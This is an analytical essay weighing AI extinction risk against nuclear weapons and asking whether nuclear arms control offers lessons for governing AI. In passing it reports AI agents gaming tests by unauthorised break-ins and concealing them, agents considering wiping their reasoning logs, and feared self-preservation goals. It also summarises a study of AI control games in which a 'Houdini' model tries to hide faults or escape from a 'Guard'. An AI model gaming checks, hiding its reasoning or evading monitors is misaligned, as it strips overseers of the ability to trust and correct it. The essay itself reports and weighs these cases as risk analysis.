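A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, while a 1 percent chance of killing 10 million amounts to 100,000. By this measure the extinction risk is the smaller danger, although anyone who also counts the people who would never be born will give it more weight.

Most of the 2026 statements are about severity. Sanders spoke of "potential" danger. When he called for a state of emergency in December, he said the possibility of AI wiping out humanity was too serious to ignore even if the experts turned out to be wrong, according to TMZ's *Bernie Sanders Warns A.I. Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). Coxon reasoned similarly in NPR's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). He asked listeners to imagine a system that could hack into any device, far surpass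 today's biologists and control every robot in the world at once. He said that if there was "even a tiny chance" of it going rogue, it would be able to dominate people completely.

In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio distinguished the severity of AI's risks from their probability. He called the severity extraordinary but granted that the future "remains uncertain and debated". He also said the dangers were real and imminent. He did not rank AI as more dangerous than atomic weapons in the speech or in his AFP interview.

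Other experts have put numbers on the probability. Hubinger put it at more than 10 percent within a decade. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026) reports that the speakers at a panel Sanders hosted in April agreed that Hinton's range of 10 to 20 percent was no exaggeration, and that Tegmark thought the risk of civilisational collapse from unregulated AI was probably a lot higher than 20 percent. These speakers gave no figure for nuclear war, so their estimates alone don't show which danger is greater. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated both in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, putting the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war.

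Ord's estimates are personal judgements, and they compare AI and nuclear weapons only on the risk of existential catastrophe. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than 5 billion people, because soot from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests. Billions of others would survive. Someone could therefore think nuclear weapons are more likely than AI to kill a billion people, and still agree with Ord that AI is more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

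The evidence for the two dangers also differs. The two bombs of August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year, which proved that atomic weapons can kill on that scale. The case for AI's severity rests on theory and on incidents in which nobody died. Coxon told NPR that the break-in at Hugging Face was "concrete proof" that an AI could decide by itself to go rogue. The break-in is good evidence for that claim, but much weaker evidence that an AI could kill millions. Coxon himself says that current systems pose no imminent threat to humanity, according to CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"*. The linguist Emily Bender dismisses the companies' claims about the power of their systems as groundless, Teknisk Ukeblad reports.

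Inference can still be a sound basis for alarm. Before July 1945 the danger of the atomic bomb was an inference too. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would sustain an explosive chain reaction. The true figure for a bare sphere is around 50 kilograms, about 80 times as much, but they were right that a bomb small enough for an aircraft could destroy the centre of a city. Their conclusion held despite the error because physicists had already measured the energy that a uranium nucleus releases when it splits, and had shown that it also releases more neutrons. AI researchers have no comparable measurement. Nobody knows how capable a system must be before it could overpower humanity, or what units to measure that capability in.

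Samuel Jay, who directs AI strategy at Metropolitan State University of Denver, said the warnings from AI developers reminded him of Los Alamos in the days before the bomb. His interviewer at Denver7 objected that the world took atomic weapons seriously only after seeing them used, and asked whether it would take such a moment with AI as well. "Probably," Jay said. He hoped it wouldn't kill thousands or millions of people.

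### Rutherford, Szilard and confident denial

In 2016 Dafoe and Russell used an anecdote about denial against Etzioni. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, read about the speech in The Times. He later recalled that he was waiting at a traffic light in London when he saw how Rutherford could be wrong. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself.

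The anecdote is a counterexample to the claim that whatever the leading expert calls impossible will not happen. Rutherford was right that firing charged particles at atoms consumed far more energy than it released, but his denial failed because neutrons offered another method. They carry no charge, so nuclei do not repel them, and James Chadwick had discovered them the year before in Rutherford's own laboratory. A sceptic about AI who shows that today's chatbots could not take over the world may be making the same mistake, if later systems work differently.

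Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin has argued that a few years earlier Rutherford privately advised a senior British official to keep an eye on atomic energy because it might one day matter for defence.

But the anecdote gives no reason to think that any particular denial is wrong. The story of the traffic light is famous because Szilard turned out to be right, and nobody would tell it now if uranium had behaved differently. He also came close to giving up. He didn't know which element would work, and he spent years on the wrong ones. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his chain-reaction patent in secret, and suggested withdrawing it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiment that revealed the splitting of uranium.

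This is a selection effect: people remember the dismissals that events overturned and forget most of the others.

| | It happened | It did not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Most experts dismissed it** | Power from the atom (1933) | Fusion in a jar at room temperature (1989) |
| **Prominent experts predicted it** | An atomic bomb (1940) | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 |

The 1989 claim came from two chemists in Utah, Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann, and most physicists rightly rejected it. The prediction about machines came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, in 1965. To learn how reliable confident denials are, someone would have to draw a fair sample of past denials and count how many proved wrong. Rutherford's would be only one of them. His case doesn't show whether people who dismiss an AI takeover, such as LeCun, are wrong, but it is a good reason to ask them which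 mechanisms they have ruled out and how.

### The calculation about the atmosphere

Physicists have also worked through how a catastrophe might happen and then denied that it would. In the summer of 1942, a group of about eight physicists met at Berkeley to discuss bomb design. Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, so perhaps the heat of a bomb would set off a reaction that spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "just incredibly unlikely", as he recalled in a 1991 interview published in full in John Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* (2015).

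Teller later gave the question to Emil Konopinski at Los Alamos, and in 1946 the two of them and Cloyd Marvin wrote up a detailed answer. A fire in the air would spread only if each heated region gained more energy from fusion than it lost. The main loss is radiation: hot electrons give off light, which escapes because air is transparent. The authors therefore compared two rates at every temperature:

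safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy gain

If the factor stays above 1, the reaction dies out. The calculation used the more dangerous assumption wherever there was doubt, for instance that nitrogen nuclei reacted whenever they came close enough to touch. Even so, the factor never fell below about 1.6, and it came that low only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce. According to the abstract in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton scattering would also drain energy from the electrons in a very large fireball and make a chain reaction in air impossible.

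The authors mentioned a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they wanted more research. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood settled the question in 1979. They found that igniting the oceans would take a bomb of 20 million megatons, even if the water held 20 times its actual content of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen.

Writers on AI sometimes get the order of events wrong. Jason Matheny, who then directed CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that physicists did the calculations only after Trinity, the first test explosion, in July 1945. He wanted people to assess the risks of AI and gene editing beforehand. That advice is sensible, but on Bethe's account the physicists had already done the calculations in 1942. Matheny also repeated a story that Enrico Fermi put the chance of disaster at 10 percent. Bethe remembered Fermi taking bets on it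 at the test site as a joke, to relieve the tension.

The figure that people now attach to this episode comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in the magazine American Weekly in 1959. He reportedly told her that he would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the world had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no way to derive such a figure from the 1946 analysis. Bethe, who had earlier said that Buck completely misunderstood Compton, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did give Buck the figure, because he never corrected her.

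The number is interesting as a limit because it indicates how much risk one senior official thought he could accept in wartime, though it is worthless as an estimate. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million comes to about 7,000 expected deaths. Hubinger's estimate for AI is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, and Anthropic continues to build more capable models, partly on the grounds that less careful rivals would otherwise build them first. If Buck quoted him correctly, Compton rejected that kind of reasoning even in the race against Germany, saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than a chance of "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

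Max Tegmark wants AI companies to do what he takes the physicists to have done:

1. Before the Trinity test, physicists calculated the chance that it would destroy humanity, and they went ahead because it was tiny.
2. Superintelligent AI might also destroy humanity.
3. So companies should calculate the chance of losing control of it before they build it.

He calls that chance the Compton constant. In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), he said "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'" and reported his own result, a 90 percent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat.

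The method comes from *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), a paper he wrote with three students. In it, AI models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to keep a "Houdini" in check. In one, the Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, the Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from a company. The paper rates the models as chess federations rate players, and estimates how often a Guard would succeed against a Houdini with 400 points more general ability. The estimated success rate is about 52 percent in a debating game, where a judge would get 50 percent by guessing, and between 9 and 14 percent in the other three.

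They also worked out how repeated risks add up. If each new generation of AI carries a probability *p* of permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after *n* generations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 10 percent per generation, that chance falls below half after seven generations.

That arithmetic is sound, but the *p* from the games does not measure the real risk. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified, that the Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to, and that acting out an escape is very different from escaping. They offer the work as a first step. The historical figure is also unreliable. Engels and colleagues give Compton's number as three in 100,000, ten times Kent's figure, while The Guardian gives one in three million.

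The bomb's designers had advantages that AI researchers lack. They were worried about one mechanism, which obeyed laws they knew well. They could assume the worst plausible value for each unknown and still get a reassuring answer. If an AI researcher assumes the worst about a superintelligent system's abilities and aims, the conclusion that everyone dies only restates the assumption. An AI system, unlike nitrogen, may also detect that it is being tested and act differently. Researchers also can't measure a superintelligent system, because none exists yet.

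Tegmark's first premise is also slightly wrong. According to Bethe, the analysis permits no meaningful statement about probability, because no plausible explosion could meet the conditions for a fire. The physicists argued that a fire could not happen, and Compton or Buck later turned that argument into odds. An AI company that wanted to follow the physicists' example would have to show why a given way of losing control could not happen, rather than give a percentage.

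Good physicists also make mistakes. In the Castle Bravo test of 1954, the designers of an American hydrogen bomb assumed that one of its two forms of lithium would add nothing to the explosion. It did, and the explosion was about two and a half times as large as they had predicted. Fallout spread over inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

Kent's lesson is more practical. He concluded that people should settle how much risk is acceptable well before an experiment, and that experts with no stake in it should help decide. He was writing about particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists first described an upper bound of roughly 1 in 10,000 on that risk as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", and withdrew the remark after he objected. AI companies could apply Kent's lesson without any new theory,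 but they have largely judged the risk of AI themselves.

### The duty to speak, and the use of fear

In June 1945 seven scientists at the University of Chicago, including Szilard and led by the physicist James Franck, sent the US government a secret report. They asked the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it on Japan, and warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. They stepped outside their field because a small group of citizens knew about a grave danger and the rest of the country did not. Days later, four senior scientists (Oppenheimer, Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton) advised the government that they could not suggest a demonstration likely to end the war.

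The Franck group reasoned that people who learn through their work of a grave danger the public can't see ought to tell the public or its representatives. This is the best nuclear precedent for the AI researchers who speak out now. Jay's advice to give weight to "the folks that are in there" applies the same idea to listeners.

How far the duty to warn applies to AI depends on what insiders know. Franck's colleagues knew that the bomb would very probably work. Researchers at AI companies have inside knowledge too, but the forecast that AI will kill everyone is their opinion, not something they secretly know. Coxon seems to accept this. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he rejects the label "whistleblower" because he was only saying publicly what researchers say to each other in private. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said he admired Coxon's courage but called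 predictions of armageddon irresponsible. A duty to warn does include a duty not to overstate, but Huang also has a financial interest, since a slowdown would reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Coxon's closest predecessor is perhaps Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who joined the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that the Germans were not close to having one. Security officials forbade him to tell his colleagues why he left, whereas Coxon could address millions of people on the evening he resigned.

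After Hiroshima the atomic scientists could speak as well. In November 1945 they formed a federation to lobby Congress. In December a group in Chicago started the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which put a clock at seven minutes to midnight on its cover in 1947. The scientists wanted civilian rather than military control of atomic energy in the United States, and international control abroad.

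The atomic scientists also set out to frighten people. "I write this to frighten you," the chemist Harold Urey told the readers of Collier's magazine in January 1946, adding that all the scientists he knew were frightened too. Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write the Franck Report and then edited the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, later said the Bulletin's purpose was to scare men into rationality.

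The historian Paul Boyer examined this campaign in *By the Bomb's Early Light* (1985). He found that the scientists deliberately used fear, hoping that terrified citizens would support international control, and that some contemporaries warned them that fear might lead to paralysis or aggression instead. Boyer argued that the fear outlasted the hope of international control and then made Americans more receptive to nuclear superiority and a crusade against communism. The scientists had taught the public to dread atomic attack, and many people saw a bigger arsenal as protection.

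The movement had one clear success. Its lobbying helped defeat a bill that would have given the military a large role in atomic energy, and in 1946 Congress created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The commission then spent much of its effort on making bombs. Alice Kimball Smith, who wrote an early history of the movement, gave the scientists much of the credit for the 1946 law. Lawrence Wittner, who studied antinuclear campaigns over several decades, thinks public pressure did eventually restrain governments. Boyer's account of the 1940s is persuasive about what the scientists intended, but their rhetoric's contribution to the arms race is harder to judge, because Stalin's takeover of eastern Europe and the Soviet bomb test of 1949 would have frightened Americans anyway.

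Something similar could happen with AI. A listener who comes to believe that superintelligence could dominate the world may conclude that nobody should build it, or that the United States must build it before China does. Coxon told NPR that companies already think this way. He compared superintelligence to the ring of power in *The Lord of the Rings*. In his comparison, each company sees a rival carrying the ring and decides it is safest to get there first.

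### The objection that a bomb has no goals

A critic can say that comparing AI with atomic weapons is misleading, because AI is either a tool, in which case the danger lies in its users, or an agent, in which case a bomb is the wrong comparison. A bomb has no goals, and it does not learn, copy itself or choose a target. Every nuclear danger so far has come from accidents or from the people and governments that own the weapons.

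Researchers who fear loss of control accept the difference but argue that it makes AI harder to control. Bengio warns of machines with "preservation goals" of their own, according to Fortune. Unlike a weapon in a silo, an agent that wanted to keep running could move itself and conceal its condition from inspectors. Coxon said on NPR that OpenAI's agents had considered wiping the logs of their own thoughts to hide from people that they had cheated.

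The reply also assumes that AI systems will have lasting goals that conflict with human wishes and will act on those goals. The break-ins of July 2026 support part of this assumption. The agents used unauthorised means to pursue a goal and tried to hide it, but the goal was a good mark on a test, not their own survival. Coxon expects that a more advanced system would naturally develop a wish not to be switched off. Researchers will have to test that hypothesis by studying AI, because weapons have no goals and their history provides no evidence for or against it.

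The reply also makes nuclear weapons sound easier to control than they are. Coxon said on Fox News that people know how to control them. People can control the devices, but their control over the governments and officers who might use them has been less certain. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide whether to believe it. He correctly judged it a false alarm.

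## Does the control of atomic weapons show how to control AI?

Many people who accept that AI could be as deadly as the atomic bomb also look to nuclear history for what governments should do about it. They want inspectors, controls on AI's raw materials, a treaty against its spread, or a balance of threats between the great powers.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), the peace researcher Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that look for lessons for AI in the control of atomic weapons. She searched two databases of journal articles, a preprint archive and the web for English-language texts that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "atoms for peace", then followed up their references. She included texts that were mainly about AI and drew explicitly on the nuclear case, but left out those that barely examined that case or made no recommendations.

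The works deal with four problems:

- *The early years of a new technology.* Toby Ord studied secrecy in the Manhattan Project. Soviet spies got past even the security at Los Alamos, so he doubts that a country with a lead in AI could count on a long head start in which to make it safe.
- *Strategy between rival states.* Stafford and colleagues combined the theory of nuclear arms races with that of patent races. In their model, spending on safety can increase the danger, because it encourages developers to release immature systems sooner.
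- *International institutions and agreements.* Many of these works consider an AI version of the IAEA.
- *Safety rules within a country.* Nuclear operators must show that certain risks stay below a fixed limit, and Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to carry the same burden.

Critics usually object that AI and atomic weapons are too different for one to guide the other. Hatz answers that much of the research comparing them doesn't depend on their being closely alike. Nuclear strategy supplies concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a rivalry precisely. Failed nuclear policies serve as warnings, and people can learn even from a successful policy that turns out not to suit AI. The radical plans of the 1940s also make it respectable to discuss equally radical plans now.

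Her selection favours that answer because she left out texts without recommendations, which probably excluded some writers who see no lessons for AI in the nuclear case. But the review shows that scholars use the comparison in several ways. Whether a particular policy would work for AI is a separate question, and the answer depends on the policy.

### An inspection agency

The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. As Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, each country declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit the declared sites, measure the material, check the layout of the buildings and install cameras. If any material is missing, the country may be diverting it to a weapon.

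This system was not designed to find sites that a country hadn't declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting, and the agency learned of it only after a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991. Dozens of countries then accepted stricter agreements that let inspectors investigate suspicious places much more easily and carry out some inspections with two hours' notice instead of 24. Baker found no known major failure of the stricter system, though it still relies heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies.

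Detecting a violation does not stop it, either. In the early 1990s inspectors found that North Korea had submitted false reports, but the country later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006.

Sam Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence in 2023, and Demis Hassabis has also cited the IAEA as an example. Academics have proposed versions that would set standards, do research and verify that countries keep to agreed limits.

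*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements, which trained experts can check against objective standards. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and they can detect particles from uranium enrichment centrifuges some distance away. No comparable method can detect that an AI system will do harm before it does any. Some researchers study what the internal parts of a neural network do, but their results are not yet conclusive enough to convince the whole field.

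This is a serious problem for an agency that is supposed to certify AI systems as harmless. But nuclear inspectors have a narrower job. They check whether a government's nuclear material is where it should be, not whether its intentions are peaceful. An AI agency could have a similar job if AI had an ingredient worth counting.

### Chips in place of uranium

The usual candidate for AI's equivalent of nuclear material is compute, meaning the chips and computing power used to train and run AI systems. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, reject most of the nuclear comparison but accept this part. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, an advanced AI model needs advanced chips, and few actors can get either in quantity. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. This supply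 chain is more concentrated than uranium's, so in this respect AI might be easier to control than the bomb.

Baker, who did his research mainly as a contractor for OpenAI's policy team, argues that inspectors could verify compliance with an AI treaty by checking the chips used to train AI models. He considers only training that uses thousands of specialised chips. Each chip might keep a record of its activity that nobody could alter without leaving traces. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were intact and in their declared locations, and the records would show whether the training had followed the rules. One rule might be to stop training a model once its hacking ability reaches a set level.

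Governments and companies would have strong objections. Baker compares the main ones with objections that states overcame in nuclear arms control.

| Objection | What states accepted for nuclear arms control | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|
| It reveals where sensitive sites are | The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their weapon bases were | Disclosure of where data centres are |
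| Inspectors could steal secrets | Inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid the design | A way to check chips without exposing data or software |
| It costs too much | Regular inspections that interrupt work at nuclear plants | Cheap mechanisms on the chips, and rules that cover only large data centres |
| Nothing like it exists | Inspections that began with research reactors and spread to all declared plants | A small first system that governments can extend |

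Baker concludes that if engineers develop secure and affordable methods and governments set up a first, incomplete system, the remaining difficulties will be no worse than ones states have already managed. This is a good answer to people who say no great power would ever tolerate such inspections, but it doesn't show that the engineers will succeed. Baker also thought in 2023 that states would pay less for AI verification than for nuclear verification, because they worried about AI less.

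Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, argues that "fissile material is not compute" in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). The IAEA can use physics to estimate roughly how much material could make a bomb: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Nobody can say how many chips it takes to make a dangerous AI, because data, training methods and design matter too. The number would also keep falling as methods improved. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a developer could reach that ability after three years with an eighth of the chips.

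Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controlling compute, accept two further limits, according to Hatz. The first is that chips are not radioactive, so hidden ones are harder to detect. The second is that a trained model is a file. Once somebody steals or publishes it, others can use it without repeating the training that needed so many chips, whereas somebody who steals a bomb design still has to obtain plutonium.

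Horowitz and Kahn raise a different objection in their AI Frontiers article. They argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or it doesn't, and that even one crude bomb changes how others treat it, while AI's strategic value rises gradually with performance. They take this as a reason to drop the nuclear model, but it may also make verification easier. An inspector who misses 25 kilograms of uranium may have missed a bomb, but if AI's value does rise gradually, one who misses a few percent of a country's chips has missed only a small advantage. Inspections would have to be nearly perfect only if superintelligence gave its first owner a decisive and lasting lead, which Horowitz and Kahn consider possible but unproven.

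### The Baruch Plan and the bargain that replaced it

The first American plan for controlling the bomb went much further than the present system. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, written by a government committee in 1946, proposed that an international authority control the raw materials and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. No country would have to guess why another was enriching uranium, because national enrichment would be a violation whatever its purpose.

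Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed, presented a version of this plan to the United Nations that June. He wanted no country to be able to veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed.

Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. Zaidi and Dafoe blame the growing hostility of the early Cold War, fears for national sovereignty, excessive secrecy and domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues emphasise that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. According to Hatz, they conclude that rivals will not see an AI agreement as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

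That lesson applies closely to current proposals, whether or not AI is like a bomb. The Global Times alleged that Amodei meant his plan of September 2026 to hold China back. Even if he didn't, a limit that starts while American companies are ahead raises the same problem as Baruch's timetable, because the country that is behind has to trust the leader first.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was less demanding. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the countries that had exploded a nuclear bomb before 1967 agreed to work towards disarmament. According to Baker, all but ten states are bound by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. Boudreaux and colleagues think the bargain became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other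 countries from acquiring nuclear weapons.

Scholars have proposed controls on AI modelled on those for nuclear technology. Under Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", member countries would regulate their most capable AI, share the benefits widely and withhold chips from countries that refuse to join. Emery-Xu and colleagues propose an "NPT+", under which a limited number of countries would have advanced AI, with rules on its use and a share of the gains for the rest. Both plans would separate a group of countries from the rest, as critics have long accused the Non-Proliferation Treaty of doing.

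A bargain of this sort needs a clear line between members who have the technology and those who don't. The nuclear treaty could draw that line by date because everyone knew which countries had exploded a bomb, but no explosion will show when a country has acquired dangerous AI. Panda, who admires the nuclear treaty, thinks it will be very hard to find a comparable bargain between countries that have advanced AI, those that nearly have it and those that don't.

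### Deterrence by sabotage

During the Cold War each superpower could have destroyed the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither could gain by striking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction, or MAD. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed an AI counterpart, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. Their argument has roughly four steps:

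1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could dominate every other state.
2. Its rivals could not rely on its promises to behave well.
3. They would therefore sabotage its project before it succeeded, through cyberattacks or, if necessary, by bombing its data centres.
4. A state that expects this will not try to get there alone.

They think this situation will arise by itself and that governments could make it safer by agreeing on a ladder of responses, moving data centres away from cities and letting rivals verify what the centres are doing. The clearest red line would be AI research that runs without people, which is close to the line that the Rome signatories drew in July 2026.

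MAD and MAIM differ in what the threat costs the state that ignores it. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, in a RAND commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote at length, point out that a state which gives up its project loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged. A small calculation shows why that matters. Suppose stopping is worth zero, winning is worth *W*, sabotage succeeds with probability *s*, and a sabotaged state loses a further amount *C* on top of its project. Leaving aside the money already spent,

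value of racing = (1 − *s*) × *W* − *s* × *C*

If *C*, the loss to a country whose AI project is sabotaged, is close to zero, racing is better than stopping unless sabotage is certain to work. If sabotage works nine times in ten, *C* must exceed a ninth of the value of winning for the threat to deter a country from racing. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), the equivalent loss is the destruction of the country.

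A rival could raise *C* by threatening to bomb data centres, but ordinary nuclear deterrence discourages such attacks. Hendrycks and Khoja compare sabotage under MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons, whereas China and the United States have them. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war over a rival's activity that looks harmless. They add that a visible intelligence explosion might change that, since the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba. Two of them argued earlier, in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), that deterrence could slow AI but not stop it for good, and that only the threat of missiles would remain if AI projects became well protected against cyberattack.

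States also have to be able to detect what they are trying to deter. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, Iskander Rehman recalls that American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the first Soviet test, in August 1949, and some officials in Washington still refused to believe the test had happened. He expects no comparable physical evidence when superintelligence appears. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* similarly calls the red lines unclear and impossible to monitor.

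In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold describes mistakes that countries could make when judging each other's AI projects. China might stockpile chips for an ordinary cloud service, and the United States might attack because it mistook this for a bid for dominance. Or American spies might count chips carefully but miss a new design that needs far fewer of them. This second mistake is plausible, since the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a cheap and capable model in January 2025. Better spying would also increase the risk of theft, because an agent who can monitor a project can steal from it.

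Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also argue that red lines don't have to be exact, since no rival has taken down the American power grid even though nobody knows precisely which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. They consider threats worthwhile even if they only slow a reckless project down.

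Their first reply is fair, because a race for superintelligence between two nuclear powers is dangerous whether or not anyone names the danger. But this makes MAIM a way of coping with an unstable situation, and the record of MAD is not evidence that MAIM would work.

Other strategists draw nearly the opposite advice from the same history. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, so that rivals gain less from attacking it. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint and reassurance. But Hendrycks and Khoja warn that heavy protection of AI projects could look like a serious escalation. Cold War stability depended both on cities staying vulnerable and on missiles in silos and submarines being able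 to survive an attack. The right advice therefore depends on whether a data centre is more like a city or a missile, and we can't determine that from nuclear history.

### Is AI simply too different?

Klyman and Piliero's objections apply to all four proposals. They say that civil and military work are sharply separated in nuclear technology but not in AI. A country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, while an AI system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

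They overstate how clearly civilian and military nuclear technology can be separated. The centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can also produce bomb fuel, which is why Iran's civilian programme caused decades of dispute, and France extracts plutonium from spent fuel for use in power stations. Baker lists dual use as a similarity between nuclear technology and AI. But inspectors can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains. Reactor fuel usually contains up to about 5 percent, and weapons use about 90 percent. No comparable measurement separates AI for drug research from AI for making poisons.

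Private companies also lead AI development. Klyman and Piliero cite a count of notable machine-learning models from 2023, in which companies built 51 and governments built two. The Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion by the Federation of American Scientists' figures, while investment in AI data centres has passed $400 billion. A government therefore can't control AI just by controlling its own laboratories. It can still inspect companies, as the IAEA inspects private nuclear power plants. Unlike with nuclear technology, though, companies rather than armies hold the most dangerous versions of AI.

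The ease of copying AI models is harder to answer. Reactors, fuel and centrifuges are difficult to move across a border unnoticed, but anyone can copy a published AI model, and users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it a little further. Controls on chips can delay the next model but cannot recall one that is already public. Horowitz and Kahn agree that export controls cause delay, but they doubt that the delay is worth as much as supporters think, partly because smugglers have already brought large numbers of advanced chips into China.

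AI is also general purpose, so almost every country and industry wants it, whereas most countries could do without nuclear power, which supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. This difference is a strong objection to any plan that restricts AI as a whole. But Baker's proposal covers only very large training runs, which few organisations can afford, and would not restrict a hospital's diagnostic software.

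The critics still draw some lessons from nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero would rather limit what governments do with AI than who can have it, but they cite a nuclear precedent. The United States shared with the Soviet Union the technology for permissive action links, which are locks that stop anyone from using a weapon without a code. Rivals could share AI safety methods in the same way. But according to Jeffrey Ding's research, which Hatz summarises, more complex safety technologies take more trust to share, because explaining them may expose secrets.

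In *From nuclear stability to AI safety*, Andrew Jones (2025) accepts that governments can't simply copy nuclear institutions, but he wants nuclear specialists to help with AI because they know how to build norms between rivals. His example is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal club of exporting countries that agree on how to sell sensitive equipment. That experience seems easier to apply to AI than the IAEA's measuring methods.

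### What happens outside the seminar room

Hatz's defence works best for readers who study the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. A scholar can learn from the failure of the Baruch Plan without believing that AI resembles uranium. Someone who hears only that AI is like nuclear weapons doesn't learn how they differ, and may conclude that AI needs the same controls.

People have drawn different lessons from the comparison with atomic weapons. Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* recounts that the US Department of Energy posted on X, "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN." The columnist Thomas Friedman used the comparison to urge the United States and China to regulate AI together. Mallory Stewart, who handled arms control in the Biden administration, and several other nuclear experts at the 2025 assembly in Chicago considered the metaphor faulty. Stewart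 argued that a nuclear weapon's basic capacity stays the same, while an AI system's keeps changing.

Hatz says nuclear history makes it possible to imagine bold international control. But it's just as easy to draw on that history to imagine a bold race, which is also simpler to explain. In 2024, according to Rendall and colleagues, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence.

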